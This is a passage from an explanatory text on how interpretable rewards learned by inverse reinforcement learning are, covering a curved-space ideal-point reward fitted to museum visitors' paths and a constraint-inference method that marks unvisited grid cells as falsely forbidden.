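Here φ(s) lists the state's features, θ is the ideal point, and d is distance in a curved space. Rusu and colleagues applied this to visitors in a museum gallery, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits as features. Their reward had 15 parameters and predicted visitors' paths better than a neural reward with 1,601, though the test used only four paths. But in curved space, the effect on the reward of approaching one exhibit depends on the distances to all the others, so no parameter can be interpreted separately. To see which states have high reward, they had to vary two distances at a time and plot the result, as one would with a neural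 network.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) explains behaviour using preferences, which differ between people, and hard constraints, which apply to everyone. In its 6 × 6 grid, one expert prefers grass, another prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. From 20 unlabelled trajectories, the method learned separate weights for the two experts and a shared list of forbidden cells.

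Such a list is about as readable as a reward can be, but this one contains a familiar mistake. The method marked the water as forbidden, but also several ordinary cells that neither expert visited. The method forbids a cell if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. If two routes are equally good and all 20 trips use the same one, forbidding the other raises the probability of the data from about one in a million to 1. Shah and colleagues attribute the false constraints to the limited data. A reader can see on the map which cells are forbidden, but has to know the area to tell which of them are safe.
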